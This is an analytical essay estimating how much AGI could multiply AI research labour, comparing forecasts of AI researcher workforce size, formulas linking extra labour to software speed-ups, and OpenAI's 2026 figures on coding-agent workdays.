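# How far AGI could multiply AI research labour, and what small early speed-ups say about a tenfold one

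## Researcher effort, compute and the pace of AI progress

AI research and development is the work of making AI systems more capable and cheaper to run. The leading companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ thousands of people to do it and give them enormous amounts of computing power, or compute. AI systems already write most of the code inside these companies, though people still step in when the systems fail or stray from the task.

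Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do all the cognitive work of AI research at least as well as top human researchers. With AGI, a company could add researchers by running more copies of a program, which is much faster than hiring. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that a single leading developer could have a workforce equivalent to millions of top researchers or more.

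That prospect raises two questions. The first is how much research labour could grow, given the quality and speed of the AI researchers and the chips they need. The second is whether a company that trebles its research labour and moves somewhat faster gives us reason to think it more likely that a several-hundredfold increase would make it move ten times as fast. The answer to the second depends on how much extra thinking can achieve when the supply of experiments stays the same.

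### What AI researchers do

Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked eight researchers about their work. They described a loop of forming a hypothesis, running an experiment, looking at the result and starting again. The ideas mattered a great deal but took little of their time. They spent most of it coding and debugging, even the senior people who also planned and managed. The loop is the same today, but the hours have surely shifted, because the interviews predate the current coding agents.

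*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives a finer breakdown. It lists over sixty tasks in six categories, and takes its name from the database that American economists use to split jobs into tasks. Some of the tasks are glamorous, such as deciding whether a new training recipe deserves a bigger run. Many are closer to maintenance, such as watching a training run for trouble or keeping a large cluster of chips working.

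More thinking can't replace experiments, because nobody can yet work out on paper which changes to an AI system will help. To test a promising idea, a researcher trains one model with the change and another without it, then compares them. Small models take less compute to train, but their results can be misleading. One of Owen's interviewees pointed to training methods that had never worked on small models but do work on large ones.

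Research needs compute as well as people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between experimental compute, which is used to test ideas, inference compute, which runs trained systems, including any AI researchers, and training compute, which goes into the final model. It cites an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

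Better thinking can get more out of the same experiments. In interviews for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, researchers named compute for large experiments, and the time experiments take to run, as likely bottlenecks. They also expected gains from better experimental design and from catching subtle bugs that spoil a result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) has since measured a similar effect, using one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.0, as the researcher on a set of AI research tasks at three levels of reasoning effort. In a fourth setting, the model had to keep thinking between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens (word fragments) or the running experiment had finished. The more it thought, the more it got out of each unit of experimental compute. This suggests that labour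 can substitute for compute to some extent, though how far is disputed.

### Labour, uplift and speed-up

Reports of AI making research faster often mix up three quantities: labour, uplift and speed-up. Suppose three bakers share one oven. If the owner hires six more, labour triples, but each baker works at the same rate as before and the oven is no bigger, so the shop might sell only 50% more loaves. If the owner instead buys dough mixers that let each baker shape twice as many loaves in an hour, the uplift is two, meaning each person gets twice as much done on their own tasks. Sales will again rise by less, because the oven's capacity hasn't changed. The speed-up is the change in loaves sold per day.

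AI research uses labour and experimental compute to produce software progress, which is AI progress from better algorithms, data and methods with the amount of compute fixed. The speed-up from added labour is the new pace of software progress divided by the pace before the labour was added. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, part of a widely read scenario of rapid AI development, calls this ratio the "AI R&D progress multiplier".

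Uplift is itself hard to define. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay by the AI safety group Redwood Research, lists several things a company might mean by it, in response to Anthropic's figures for a model called Claude Mythos Preview. One is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. This overstates AI's benefit, because employees did some of that work only because AI made it easy. Redwood Research prefers to ask how much faster every employee would have to work without AI, at everything from meetings to coding, to leave the company as well off as it is now. This second number can be far smaller than the first.

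A speed-up compares the pace of progress just before the added labour with the pace just after, so it leaves out later changes. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who then improve the software again. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) treats this later acceleration separately from the initial speed-up. The acceleration depends on the returns to research effort, r, which measures whether better software adds research labour faster than new ideas get harder to find. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, so even a small initial speed-up can grow if r is high, while a large one can fade if r is low.

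### From software to AI progress as a whole

AI progress comes partly from better software and partly from companies training on more chips every year. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, combines the two in a quantity called effective compute (METR, 2025). If a new model is trained with twice the compute of an old one, and its methods need half the compute to reach the same performance, effective compute has gone up fourfold.

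Suppose that happens every year: one doubling from chips and one from software. Now let software move ten times as fast while the supply of chips grows as before. In a year there are ten doublings from software and one from chips, eleven in all where there used to be two. AI progress as a whole is 5.5 times as fast. In general, if software accounts for a fraction f of progress,

overall speed-up = (1 − f) + f × software speed-up

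and with f at one half that is 0.5 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5. A tenfold speed-up of AI progress as a whole would need a nineteenfold software speed-up. Redwood Research puts the software fraction higher, at about two thirds, which turns a tenfold software speed-up into a sevenfold overall one.

The formula treats software and chips as separable, but they are not entirely so, because some methods help much only in large training runs. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains when training compute is high but rather small ones when it is low. If much of software progress is like that, a burst of new methods would help less until the chips caught up, and the formula overstates the overall effect.

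### Two formulas for extra labour

How does the software speed-up depend on labour? Let L be the amount of research labour relative to today, so that L = 1 now and L = 10 means ten times as much, and keep experimental compute fixed. The simplest answer is a power law:

speed-up = L^s

The exponent s, the labour share, is the percentage by which the pace of progress rises when labour rises by one per cent. Economists call this ratio of percentage changes an elasticity. If s were 1, ten times the labour would give ten times the pace, and if it were 0, adding labour would not change the pace.

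Redwood Research's best guess for s is 0.55, with the remaining 0.45 belonging to compute, and it finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. A tenfold speed-up takes about 66 times today's labour if s is 0.55, 27 times if it is 0.7, and more than 2,000 times if it is 0.3. Redwood Research trusts the formula only for labour increases of less than about thirtyfold, and the results for 0.55 and 0.3 exceed that limit.

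The exponent also explains how a large uplift can produce a modest speed-up. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher who estimated uplift at Anthropic from the growth in its code, noted that with Redwood Research's exponent, an uplift of 2.83 gives a speed-up of 1.77.

Under the power law, every doubling of labour multiplies the pace by the same factor, forever. Many economists would find that too generous when compute stands still. Their usual alternative is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution form, or CES:

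speed-up = [s·L^ρ + (1 − s)]^(1/ρ)

Here s is again labour's share at today's mix of labour and compute, and 1 − s is compute's share. ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists more often quote the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ). Kwa uses left and right shoes as an example of complements, since a second left shoe is useless without a second right one. Inputs like these have a σ near 0 and a very negative ρ. Butter and margarine are Kwa's example of substitutes, where more of one makes up for less of the other, σ is well above 1 and ρ is positive. Between these cases, as ρ approaches 0, σ approaches 1 and the CES formula turns into the power law.

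When ρ is negative, there is a ceiling on how much extra labour can speed up software progress. A large number raised to a negative power is close to zero, so as L grows, the term s·L^ρ approaches zero and the speed-up approaches (1 − s)^(1/ρ). With s = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, the ceiling is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7, so a company's software progress would never go six times as fast, however many researchers it added. The table shows some other cases, all with s = 0.5.

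| ρ | σ | Speed-up from 100 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (power law) | 1 | 10 | none |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |

All four curves have the same slope, s, at L = 1 and diverge only as labour grows, so a small early speed-up is weak evidence about a large later one.

Chan and colleagues support the case for large speed-ups with the intuition that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or slower. It probably would, but this tells us little about how much extra labour would speed progress up. The CES formula also predicts a sharp slowdown, and the slowdown is sharpest where the ceiling on speed-ups is lowest. With s = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, a tenth of the labour cuts the pace to about a quarter, while ten times the labour raises it only 2.4-fold.

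### Whether the ceiling is real

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues most directly against low ceilings. If ρ were −0.4, close to one estimate for American manufacturing, adding unlimited superintelligent researchers to a company today would speed up its software progress less than sixfold. Forethought finds any ceiling below tenfold implausible, because such researchers could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and tune every layer of the software. It settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0. This argument relies on intuition about the point in dispute, and Forethought concedes that a sceptic could simply accept the low ceiling.

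Its doubts about the estimates themselves seem to me-free readers of the economics harder to shrug off.

*Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "Its doubts about the estimates themselves are harder to shrug off."*

Economists usually estimate ρ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, but AGI could change that ratio by factors of hundreds or thousands. Their data also cover the effects of adding workers, but not of workers thinking faster or better. Over longer periods, the estimates tend to rise towards 0, perhaps because firms reorganise around whatever is abundant.

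It is also disputed what the scarce input is. Researchers need experiments, and more efficient algorithms let them run more on the same chips. Sceptics reply that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that these need more compute as the models grow. Forethought answers that companies can run far fewer such experiments than ten years ago, relative to the size of their models, yet progress has not slowed. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested both descriptions of the scarce input on data from AI companies, with results that Cunningham and colleagues call inconclusive.

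### More researchers or faster ones

Both formulas take labour as a single number, but labour can increase in parallel, with more researchers working at once, or serially, with the same researchers thinking and working faster. Redwood Research considers a given increase in parallel labour much less useful than the same increase in serial labour, and its exponent of 0.55 applies to the serial kind. Putting a headcount into that formula will therefore give too large a speed-up.

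Two old rules from computing help explain why doubling the staff rarely doubles the output. Both appear in *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on human effort in AI-assisted work. Under Amdahl's law, if a tenth of a job consists of steps that must happen in order, adding workers can't make the whole job more than ten times as fast. Brooks's law concerns the need for communication, which can grow faster than the staff. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to keep each other informed, and twenty people form 190.

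Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that a second research team adds almost nothing if it discovers the same algorithm as the first, whereas a second identical factory still produces more goods. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful pieces and combine the results. Experiments also take time because each training run contains computations that depend on earlier ones in the same run. More chips allow more runs side by side, but they don't make any single run instant.

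Trammell therefore doubts that the power law can hold for enormous workforces, even with plenty of compute. A project can absorb only so many researchers at any moment, and raising that limit takes research too. The limit may start higher for AI researchers than for people, since new copies can begin with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. But copies of one model also share its biases, so they may all have the same bad ideas.

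## How large a workforce of AI researchers could be

To estimate how many AI researchers a company could run, divide the tokens its computers can generate in a day by the tokens it takes to do one researcher's daily work. Chan and colleagues do this for OpenAI. They estimate that its inference compute can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, or ten trillion. For a day's research they use 500,000 tokens, the average that models generated in runs of up to eight hours on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Then

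10^13 ÷ (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7

which is 20 million researchers. The 500,000 could be wrong by about a factor of ten either way, so their range runs from 2 million to 200 million.

Leading AI companies employ thousands of people, not all of whom do research. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a frontier company with 4,000 employees. A workforce of 20 million AI researchers would be 5,000 times as large as that staff, with a range of 500 to 50,000 times.

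### Counting tokens

The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025), which estimates OpenAI's daily tokens in two ways. The first is based on computing capacity. OpenAI had chips equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and used about 44% of that capacity to run models, enough for roughly 10^25 arithmetic operations a day. Each token from GPT-5, its main model at the time, probably took 100 to 600 billion operations, so the chips could generate roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second is based on usage. ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day, at perhaps 4,000 tokens each, and other software that calls OpenAI's models brought the total to about 20 trillion tokens. The two estimates agree fairly well, and Google reported a similar volume for its own models, about 35 trillion a day.

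The number of tokens in a day's work is much harder to estimate. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. If one GPT-5 token were equivalent to one human token, OpenAI could have run 80 million workers. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. At that rate, a workday takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI could have run only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two approaches and got a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

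*EpiBench* (2026), a benchmark of long research workflows, allows a rough check. Kimi-K2.5 generated 1.9 million tokens on work that took human experts about 39 hours, or some 380,000 tokens for every eight hours of expert time. That is close to the 500,000 that Chan and colleagues use. But the agents succeeded far less often than the experts, so the figure reflects the tokens used in attempting a day's work, not necessarily completing it. The RE-Bench figure has the same weakness because it is an average over runs, regardless of the quality of their results.

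Kimi-K2.5 also read 36 million tokens. An agent rereads its instructions, files and earlier steps every time it acts, which takes compute too. In *RecreationWorld* (2026), which tests agents on long computer tasks, attempts averaged between 23 and 259 million input tokens, depending on the model and operating system. Reading a token takes less compute than writing one, especially when the system can reuse earlier results, but a count of output tokens leaves out reading entirely. If reading a token took a twentieth as much compute as writing one, including it would double the compute Kimi-K2.5 needed and halve the number of researchers a company could run.

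An older method assumes that an AI researcher needs as much computation as a human brain, perhaps 10^15 operations a second. Epoch AI calculates that, on this assumption, OpenAI's inference chips could have run only about 100,000 researchers, some seventy times fewer than Epoch's median estimate. The brain figure is very uncertain, and Greenblatt and Lifland think it could be ten times lower, which would allow a million researchers.

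### Copies and speed

The total doesn't determine how many AI researchers there are, because a company can run many slow copies or fewer fast ones. Ten trillion tokens a day would be enough for 20 million copies that each do one day's work per day. It would also be enough for 400,000 copies that each do fifty days' work per day, if each of these could generate about 290 tokens a second. The fast copies are probably worth more, because the company has to divide the work among fewer of them.

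Several forecasts give the number of AI copies and their speed separately. Davidson and Houlden, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), replace every human researcher with 30 AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in labour. In one example they start from 30,000 such systems. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine 200,000 copies at 50 times human speed. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt guesses 20,000 copies, also at 50 times human speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* has a million copies at that speed by the end of 2027, but these are superintelligent systems that arrive after a burst of progress in algorithms.

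| Source | Copies | Speed (human = 1) | Total, in researcher equivalents | Multiple of a staff of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | 30,000 | 30 | 900,000 | 225 |
| Redwood Research | 20,000 | 50 | 1 million | 250 |
| Epoch AI | no split | no split | 7 million | 1,750 |
| Greenblatt and Lifland | 200,000 | 50 | 10 million | 2,500 |
| Chan and colleagues | no split | no split | 20 million | 5,000 |
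| AI 2027 | 1 million | 50 | 50 million | 12,500 |

Forethought's multiple is lower here than its own 900 because 30,000 systems, at 30 per person, would replace a staff of only 1,000.

The agreement between these figures is weaker evidence than it looks. Greenblatt and Lifland took theirs largely from AI 2027, although Greenblatt reports reaching similar numbers independently. Forethought chose its 30 and 30 as a definition, so that everyone could discuss the same case. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* uses the same pair of numbers to define a "superhuman coder", a system that only has to do the coding part of AI research.

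Faster thinking accounts for only a factor of 5 in Redwood Research's estimate that each copy works 50 times as fast as a person. Working day and night contributes a factor of 3, better coordination a factor of 2, and varying how hard the AI thinks and handing easy steps to a smaller, faster model another 2. The product is 60, which Greenblatt rounds down to 50. The last two factors are the most speculative. Without them the speed is 15, and 20,000 copies would do the work of 300,000 people.

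### The running cost of the first AGI

Chan and colleagues assume that expert-level AI researchers will cost about as much to run as today's systems. This could easily be wrong at first, because AI systems can often do better by thinking for longer, so the first one to match top researchers may be very expensive to run. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) also warn in *From AGI to ASI* that more advanced AIs might need much more compute.

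Greenblatt and Lifland accept that the first AI researchers may be fewer and slower than their 200,000 copies. Their figure is for some time later, once costs have fallen. They assume that the company has 10 million H100s, about nine times what OpenAI had in 2025, and uses a fifth of them to run AI researchers. That comes to a fifth of an H100 for each researcher equivalent. At that rate, the 480,000 H100s that OpenAI used to run models in 2025 would support 2.4 million researcher equivalents, near the bottom of Chan and colleagues' range.

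### Chips for customers and experiments

Generating ten trillion tokens a day uses all of OpenAI's inference compute, including what it uses to serve customers. Giving all of it to AI researchers would mean turning those customers away and losing the revenue. AI 2027 forecasts that a leading company will use only 6% of its compute to run AI researchers, with 35% going to experiments, 20% to synthetic training data, and another 20% shared between training runs and outside customers. If OpenAI used 6% of its chips for AI researchers instead of 44%, the 20 million AI researchers would fall to 2.7 million.

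A company that could run 20 million AI researchers might not want that many, because each would have so little computing power for experiments. In 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 620,000 H100s for training and experiments. That is about 155 chips each for 4,000 people, but 20 million AI researchers would each get one chip for only 45 minutes a day. A company with that many researchers would surely move some chips from running them to running experiments, so the most useful workforce is smaller than the largest one it could run.

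### Quality against quantity

Counting researchers in a single unit assumes that enough weak researchers can equal a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible for AI research, because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give an example from chess. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player, beat a "world" team in which four world-class players suggested moves and tens of thousands of people analysed them and voted.

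The objection is weaker for AGI as defined here, because every copy is at least as good as a top researcher. Research labour might even grow by more than the headcount does, since the copies would replace people of mixed ability. Forethought expects the best human researcher to be worth much more than 30 average ones.

But good research may take more tokens. The models behind the 500,000-token figure were not top researchers. If a system could match a top researcher only by attempting each piece of work ten times and keeping the best result, a day's research would take 5 million tokens, and the workforce would shrink from 20 million researchers to 2 million.

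### A workforce of near-identical copies

Copies of one model share its biases, so a large group of them may find fewer good ideas than expected for its size. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that companies will have solved this problem and don't estimate the loss if they haven't.

Copying has advantages too. Genewein and colleagues note that identical systems can pool what they learn by averaging the changes that training makes to each of them. A company could also give one copy many lifetimes' worth of experience in a speciality, then run as many copies of that specialist as it needs. A workforce with hundreds of specialities would be less uniform, but it is unclear whether it would have as many different ideas as a human staff.

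### A pessimistic total

The effects of these worries multiply. The table starts from 20 million researchers and changes one assumption at a time. The share of chips comes from AI 2027, and the number of tokens per day is the top of Chan and colleagues' range. The last two changes use round numbers chosen for illustration.

| Assumption | Original estimate | Pessimistic value | Researchers left |
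|---|---|---|---|
| Share of chips running AI researchers | 44% | 6% | 2.7 million |
| Tokens for a day's research | 500,000 | 5 million | 270,000 |
| Compute per token | as today | ten times as much | 27,000 |
| Work that copies duplicate | none | half | 14,000 |

The result is about 3.4 times a staff of 4,000. AGI would therefore not guarantee an enormous increase in labour on its first day.

Still, several things would have to go badly to produce a number that low. The higher token count and the higher compute per token partly reflect the same worry, that good research needs more computation. With today's compute per token, the total is about 140,000, or 34 times the staff. The company could also move chips from serving customers to research. If it used the full 44% for research, even the 14,000 would become 100,000, or 25 times the staff. The calculation also uses OpenAI's chips from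 around 2025, and companies keep adding more. An increase of hundreds or thousands of times remains the better guess, with a few tens of times as a bad case.

### Growth after the first day

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that, if current trends last until AI matches human researchers, AI research effort will then grow at least 25-fold a year. Each year, better software lets the same chips run about ten times as many copies at a given level of ability, and the supply of chips for running AI grows about 2.5-fold, which together make 25-fold growth. At that rate, even the pessimistic estimate of 14,000 researchers would grow to 350,000 in a year.

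The tenfold figure is based mainly on prices. In late 2022 OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for GPT-3.5. Less than three years later, a model that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, cost about $0.04 per million, a 500-fold drop. But competition and cheaper chips also lower prices. Cheaper chips help companies add so much computing power each year, so the 25-fold figure includes part of their effect twice.

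More recent estimates separate software gains from falling prices. Genewein and colleagues cite two studies of the price of reaching a fixed test score since 2023, one finding that it fell five- to tenfold a year and the other thirteenfold. They put the gain from more efficient algorithms at only about threefold a year. Tadepalli uses an estimate of 3.2-fold, based on the cost of answering graduate-level science questions, and gets 2.5-fold after combining it with estimates from training. With a yearly gain of 3.2-fold instead of tenfold, the workforce would grow eightfold a year instead of 25-fold.

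MacAskill and Moorhouse's second argument for the tenfold figure is shaky. Effective compute for training grows at least tenfold a year, and they assume that each doubling halves the cost of running a model of fixed ability. But they calculate in a footnote that, for language models trained with the standard balance of size and data, halving the running cost takes four times the effective compute. A tenfold gain would then cut running costs by a factor of 3.2, the same as Tadepalli's figure.

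The 2.5-fold growth in chips is based on the total computing power of Nvidia chips in use, which has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, and on the revenue growth of AI companies. It assumes that companies keep dividing their chips between training and running models as they do now. It doesn't include gains from better software. With a fixed stock of chips, the workforce would still grow tenfold a year on MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure and about threefold on the newer figures.

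An AI workforce that grew eightfold or 25-fold a year would grow faster than OpenAI's staff has, but by a much smaller margin than a comparison with all the world's researchers suggests. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare their 25-fold growth with the number of human researchers worldwide, which grows by about 4% a year. According to a figure that Tadepalli cites, OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year, which means doubling every ten months. A workforce that grew eightfold a year would double every four months, and one that grew 25-fold would double in under three.

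Estimates of the growth rate vary widely. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case, where training runs stop growing and other trends slow, growth is fivefold a year over a decade. They also mention a rate of 75-fold, which includes gains from improving models after their main training. Chan and colleagues say that efficiency gains at the current pace would make the AI workforce a hundred times larger within "months or years". The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. A hundredfold increase would take four years at 3.2-fold growth a year, or two years at tenfold. All these rates come from a period when people did most of the research, and simulations such as Forethought's are meant to estimate how the rates would change once AI does it.

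### More workers or better ones

Better software can make AI researchers more numerous or more able. An efficiency gain lets a system do the same work with less compute, so a company can run more copies on the same chips. A capability gain lets the company train a better system with the same training compute, which improves each copy but need not change the number of copies.

Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth and argues that efficiency gains and capability gains can't replace each other. With efficiency gains alone, a company can run more copies of its AI, but they can all do only the same limited set of tasks, and the tasks left to people delay the rest. If only capability improves, AI can do more of the tasks, but the same chips have to cover all of them. This argument applies before AGI, while some tasks still need people. After that, a capability gain means doing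 the work better.

Forecasters usually count better researchers as more researchers, because formulas for the pace of progress represent labour as a single number. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to capability gains, but call this assumption "potentially questionable". Forethought asks how many extra copies of a model would speed up research as much as a better model would. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that doubling the effective compute used to train a model is worth 1.7 doublings of the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Forethought uses two, so it counts doubling effective compute as quadrupling the workforce.

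Redwood Research mostly treats quality separately from the number and speed of copies. Greenblatt guesses that ten times the effective compute gives three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and about 1.2 standard deviations of ability within a profession. One standard deviation is the distance from the median professional to someone better than 84% of the field. Six such increases, or a million times the effective compute, would turn the 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed into about 20 million at 200 times. They would do the work of 4 billion people, and each would be about six standard deviations above the best humans.

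That is a 4,000-fold increase in numbers and speed. Applying Forethought's exchange rate to the same millionfold gain would give a workforce a trillion times as large. Most of the difference comes from expressing quality as extra copies. The exchange rate may work for small improvements, where a slightly better researcher is worth a few more colleagues. For a millionfold gain, it has the same problem as the example of the students and Radford, because perhaps no number of ordinary researchers could do what the better ones do. Forethought itself uses Greenblatt's estimate to describe what such a gain would produce.

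Greenblatt's figure for ability is uncertain too. It is based partly on exams, on which GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 with ten to thirty times the effective compute. The link between brain size and IQ in people would suggest a gain of two to six standard deviations for each tenfold increase, and results from the Go program AlphaGo Zero would suggest two to four.

MacAskill and Moorhouse avoid the conversion by holding ability fixed, which they think probably makes their 25-fold figure too low. A company could instead use the same gains to run fewer, smarter researchers, and MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people who use AI in practice already tend to choose models close to the best available.

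## Three agent-workdays for each human workday at OpenAI in 2026

By one count, OpenAI's research labour had more than tripled by the summer of 2026. Its researchers hand much of their work to coding agents, AI systems that write code, run it and launch experiments with limited supervision. The company's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) compares the hours these agents run with the hours people work. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they ran for fewer hours than people worked.

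OpenAI's second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), came out in November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the report's October figure as 5.7 agent-workdays a day for each researcher. OpenAI may not have calculated this figure in the same way as the earlier one. If it did, agent runtime grew by more than 80% in about two months.

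Spending grew even faster. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. By October the median was $2,400 a day, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at $23,000 a day. These figures fit the trend in Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

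Median spending quadrupled while average runtime less than doubled. Some of that gap may come from comparing a median with an average, but an agent-workday in October probably also used more computation, or a more expensive model, than one in August. This is an early sign that hours are a poor unit for measuring agent labour.

### What the agents do

OpenAI classified its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of AI research tasks. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring of training runs. High-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the output. People set the research priorities and decided which results to follow up.

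Some of the agents' help is visible outside the code. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team ended its sessions and now spends the time improving its systems. Posts also declined in a main internal channel where researchers ask other teams for technical support.

The agents still need a lot of human help. In the six months before the September report, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI nevertheless believes it has met its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

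The November figures give the share of tasks that agents finished without anyone stepping in. According to The Rundown AI, that share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. According to Udinmwen, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex tasks in inference code, the software that serves trained models to users.

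Doubling a success rate can more than double the time saved. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and that explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour whether or not the agent succeeds. At a success rate of 23%, delegating saves 0.69 hours of work on average and takes 0.5 hours, a net gain of 11 minutes. At 46%, the net gain is 53 minutes, more than four times as much. If explaining and checking took an hour and a half, delegating would take more time than it saved at either rate.

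But better agents may explain only part of the change in the percentages, because the mix of tasks changed between March and October and researchers may have got better at choosing what to delegate. The rates therefore describe how well delegation works at OpenAI, which is what matters for its labour supply, but they are a poor guide to how agents would do on the work researchers keep for themselves.

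### Converting agent-workdays into labour

The 3.1 figure is based on how long the agents ran, not on how much they got done. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, understandably describes it as more than three days of research output for each day that people work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly points out that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times the runtime gives 3.1 times the scientific output.

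To turn runtime into effective labour, let q be the value of an agent-workday as a fraction of a human workday. For every day that people work, total labour is then

total labour = 1 + 3.1q

where the 1 is the people's own work. The table gives the totals for several values of q, and repeats them for October's figure of 5.7 on the assumption that OpenAI counted it in the same way.

| Value of an agent-workday (q) | Total labour, mid-August | Total labour, October |
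|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 6.7 |
| 0.65 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| 0.25 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 0.12 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

These totals are multiples of the labour of a staff with no agents. The increase over the summer was smaller, because agents were already contributing in the spring. If agents ran for almost one workday per human workday in late May, and q was 0.65 throughout, labour rose from 1.65 to 3.0 by mid-August, a factor of 1.8.

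There are several reasons to expect a low q. Agents fail at many tasks, and some of their successes repeat another agent's work. An agent may log a full workday watching a training run that a person would have checked a few times between other tasks. Supervision also takes time out of the human workday. If a researcher spends a quarter of the day on it, and the agents' 3.1 workdays produce as much as 1.24 human ones, the total is 0.75 + 1.24, or about 2 human workdays. The agents' q appears to be 0.4, but subtracting the quarter-day of supervision lowers it to 0.32.

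On some tasks, though, q could be well above 1, because agents write code much faster than people do. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes one such task. A researcher gave GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model in July, a loosely worded instruction to carry out the later stages of Luna's training. Sol found suitable settings, picked the chips and ran the job. Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, said that Sol mostly adapted the existing recipe for its own training, but estimated that the job would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps two more weeks, or about 20 human workdays. If Sol spent five agent-workdays on it, each was worth four human workdays.

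The average matters most, and two pieces of evidence suggest that it is low. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had language models estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributor-days contained more than 24 hours' worth of such work, up from 2% a year earlier. Twenty-four hours is three ordinary workdays, so on the other 92% of days these engineers produced at most three workdays' worth. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less, or built it differently.

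The comparison is loose because these engineers work on a product, the data predate the steepest rise in agent use, and accepted changes to one public codebase leave out whatever else the engineers did that day. Still, for the total to be three in mid-August, q would have to be about 0.65, and there is no evidence in the Codex data that an ordinary day was that productive.

The second piece of evidence is a survey of 101 people in OpenAI's November report. According to The Rundown AI, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If that is a fair trade, 60% of a team with agents gets as much done as the whole team without them, so agents multiply each person's output by 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.67. Dividing the extra 0.67 by 5.7 agent-workdays gives a q of only 0.12.

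The second decimal place means little because the question was hypothetical. Respondents may have imagined losing their least useful colleagues, in which case 40% would overstate the agents' value. They may also have compared frontier agents with slightly older ones instead of with none, which would understate it. Similar surveys at Anthropic have produced much higher numbers, with staff reporting a fourfold gain in productivity.

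The value of q probably also falls as each researcher runs more agents, because the first agent gets the most suitable task and the others get less suitable ones. In October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once. A rise from 3.1 to 5.7 agent-workdays would then add less labour than the table implies, unless better models made up the difference.

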